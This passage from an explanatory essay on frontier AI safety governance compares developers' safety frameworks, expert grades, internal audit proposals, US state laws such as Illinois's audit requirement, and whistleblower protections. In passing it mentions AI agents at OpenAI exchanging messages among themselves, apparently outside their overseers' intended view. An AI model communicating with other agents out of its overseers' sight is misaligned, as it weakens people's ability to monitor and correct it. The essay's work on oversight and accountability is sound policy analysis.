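The scores cover what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual technical summary, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The researchers also scored whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was. OpenAI earned 90 percent for a board committee whose members, apart from its chair, also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The score alone would suggest that the committee was independent of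 the board.

Anthropic's scores are out of date because they are based on version 2.2 of its scaling policy. Version 3 added outside reviews of some risk reports but dropped the commitment to pause, so a new assessment would probably raise some scores and lower others.

SaferAI also has a conflict of interest because it helped G42 write the framework that came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

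The study also found that Google DeepMind's framework had become less specific. An earlier version named three councils that would review its response to dangerous capabilities. The September 2025 version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still review the response, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible.

### The summer 2026 grades

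The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on their conduct as well as their documents. The experts used evidence collected up to June 3, before the Hugging Face intrusion.

| | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− |
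| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

The reviewers' criticisms are more useful than the letter grades. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement. Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases.

The reviewers based these grades on SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, so the grades don't independently confirm SaferAI's scores. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each criterion. One of the seven leads Encode, whose staff helped write the Not For Private Gain assessment of OpenAI. The criticisms may still be right, and several follow directly from OpenAI's own text, but a company that received a C could reasonably ask for a panel with fewer ties to its critics.

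### Would internal auditors help?

Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, although auditors who report to the board are standard at listed companies and financial firms. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three kinds of audit that a developer could run:

- **Models.** Auditors check whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether protections hold up under attack. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest.
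- **Systems.** Auditors check who can reach a model, what the company logs and whether its monitoring catches misuse.
- **Governance.** Auditors check who makes decisions, who can override them and whether warnings reach the right people. This is the cheapest kind, and its results last longest.

A systems audit could have caught the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters. A governance audit could check how often OpenAI's staff meet the 30-minute limit for showing that an alert is false. Neither audit requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so auditors need less of the expertise that outside reviewers often lack.

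Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists. Employees can see secrets that a company would hesitate to show an outside firm, while the specialists add independence. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release about three models between yearly audits, so it would need to check its models more often than its governance.

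The proposal draws on auditing standards and practice in other industries, and there is no evidence yet that it would work at a frontier developer. Internal auditors would themselves be employees, probably with shares in the company, and a board that agreed with management could ignore them. But they could look for problems that no one had thought to mention in a risk report.

### What does the law require?

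The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the code requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose employees or outsiders for this work. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine companies that fail to meet their duties.

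In the United States, three states have passed similar laws for large frontier developers, roughly those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Company must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
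| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California and New York require companies to describe how they use outside assessors, but let each company choose the assessor and terms. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators dropped the audits and whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts.

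Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed the act on July 6 and that no other state requires such an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and must assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

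The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. It can't pay more for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois already has part of a solution, because it will charge large developers for the cost of administering the act. Legislators could amend the law so that the state assigns auditors and pays them from the same fund.

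The audit covers only whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether its risk judgments were right, and a lenient framework is easier to follow. For any company large enough for the audit rule to apply, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the previous year's revenue, so bad publicity from a failed audit may be the greater deterrent.

A bill in the New York State Assembly (2026), which went to committee on July 29, would bring the state closer to the American system for financial auditors. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited reviewers. The state could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation and temporarily bar its former staff from taking jobs at a developer. Reviewers would publish their own summaries and check whether a developer's redactions were lawful. The redaction check would be useful for reports such as METR's heavily redacted one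 on automated research.

### Who can report a danger?

The Illinois act protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state, a federal authority or a manager. They must have good reason to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a serious public danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Developers must update the person who reported the concern every month and share the reports with directors every quarter, withholding each report from any director it accuses. The whistleblower provisions start in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California already has similar protections.

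These special protections cover only employees with responsibility for safety incidents. They would not have covered the members of the OpenAI team that noticed the company's agents exchanging messages if those members had no such responsibility. Illinois's general whistleblower law would still cover reports that a company had broken the act, but employees may notice something worrying that isn't evidence of a violation.

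Company policies could fill some of this gap. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company, which shows why a good policy does not guarantee that people feel free to speak.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Illinois's act lets developers follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule also requires independent audits. A federal law that overrode the act could remove the audits.

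### Is the comparison fair?

AI developers could reply that safeguards were easier to establish in medicine and nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that rapid change has left the AI field without a stable scientific consensus, and that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems. A committee monitoring a clinical trial can count deaths, while an AI reviewer has to infer the risk of a disaster from indirect tests. There are also few qualified AI reviewers, and many work for the developers.

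Stelling and colleagues' scores partly support this objection. They calculated that a company combining the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies can't copy a good way to measure catastrophic risk if nobody has one. But the median governance score was only 20 percent, even though companies could copy governance practices such as a board committee.

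Critics can answer that uncertainty makes independence more important, because unclear evidence leaves more room for motivated reasoning.

In the earlier example of insiders and an outsider, the insiders' mean squared error could not fall below 1.5, however many of them there were, because their shared bias contributed 1 and the correlation between their personal errors contributed 0.5. The outsider's was 1.44. If poor measurement doubled the insiders' bias and everyone's personal errors, these figures would quadruple to 6 and 5.76, and the outsider's error would still be lower by the same proportion. Uncertainty therefore favours insiders only if it harms outsiders' judgment more than theirs, and it strengthens the case for outsiders only if it increases bias more than personal errors.

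The answer probably depends on the subject. METR said it lacked the expertise to judge dangers in biology and cybersecurity, so its errors there could easily have been larger than the insiders' bias. On automated research, Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could easily have been biased, and METR didn't need rare expertise to see the flaw in the survey's answer options.

Medicine also began using committees to judge accumulating trial results before the methods for doing so were settled. The Greenberg report came out 12 years before O'Brien and Fleming published their stopping boundary in 1979, so early committees had much less statistical guidance than their successors. Rapid change is a good reason not to copy Naval Reactors' detailed specifications, but a head of safety could have a fixed term however fast the technology changed.
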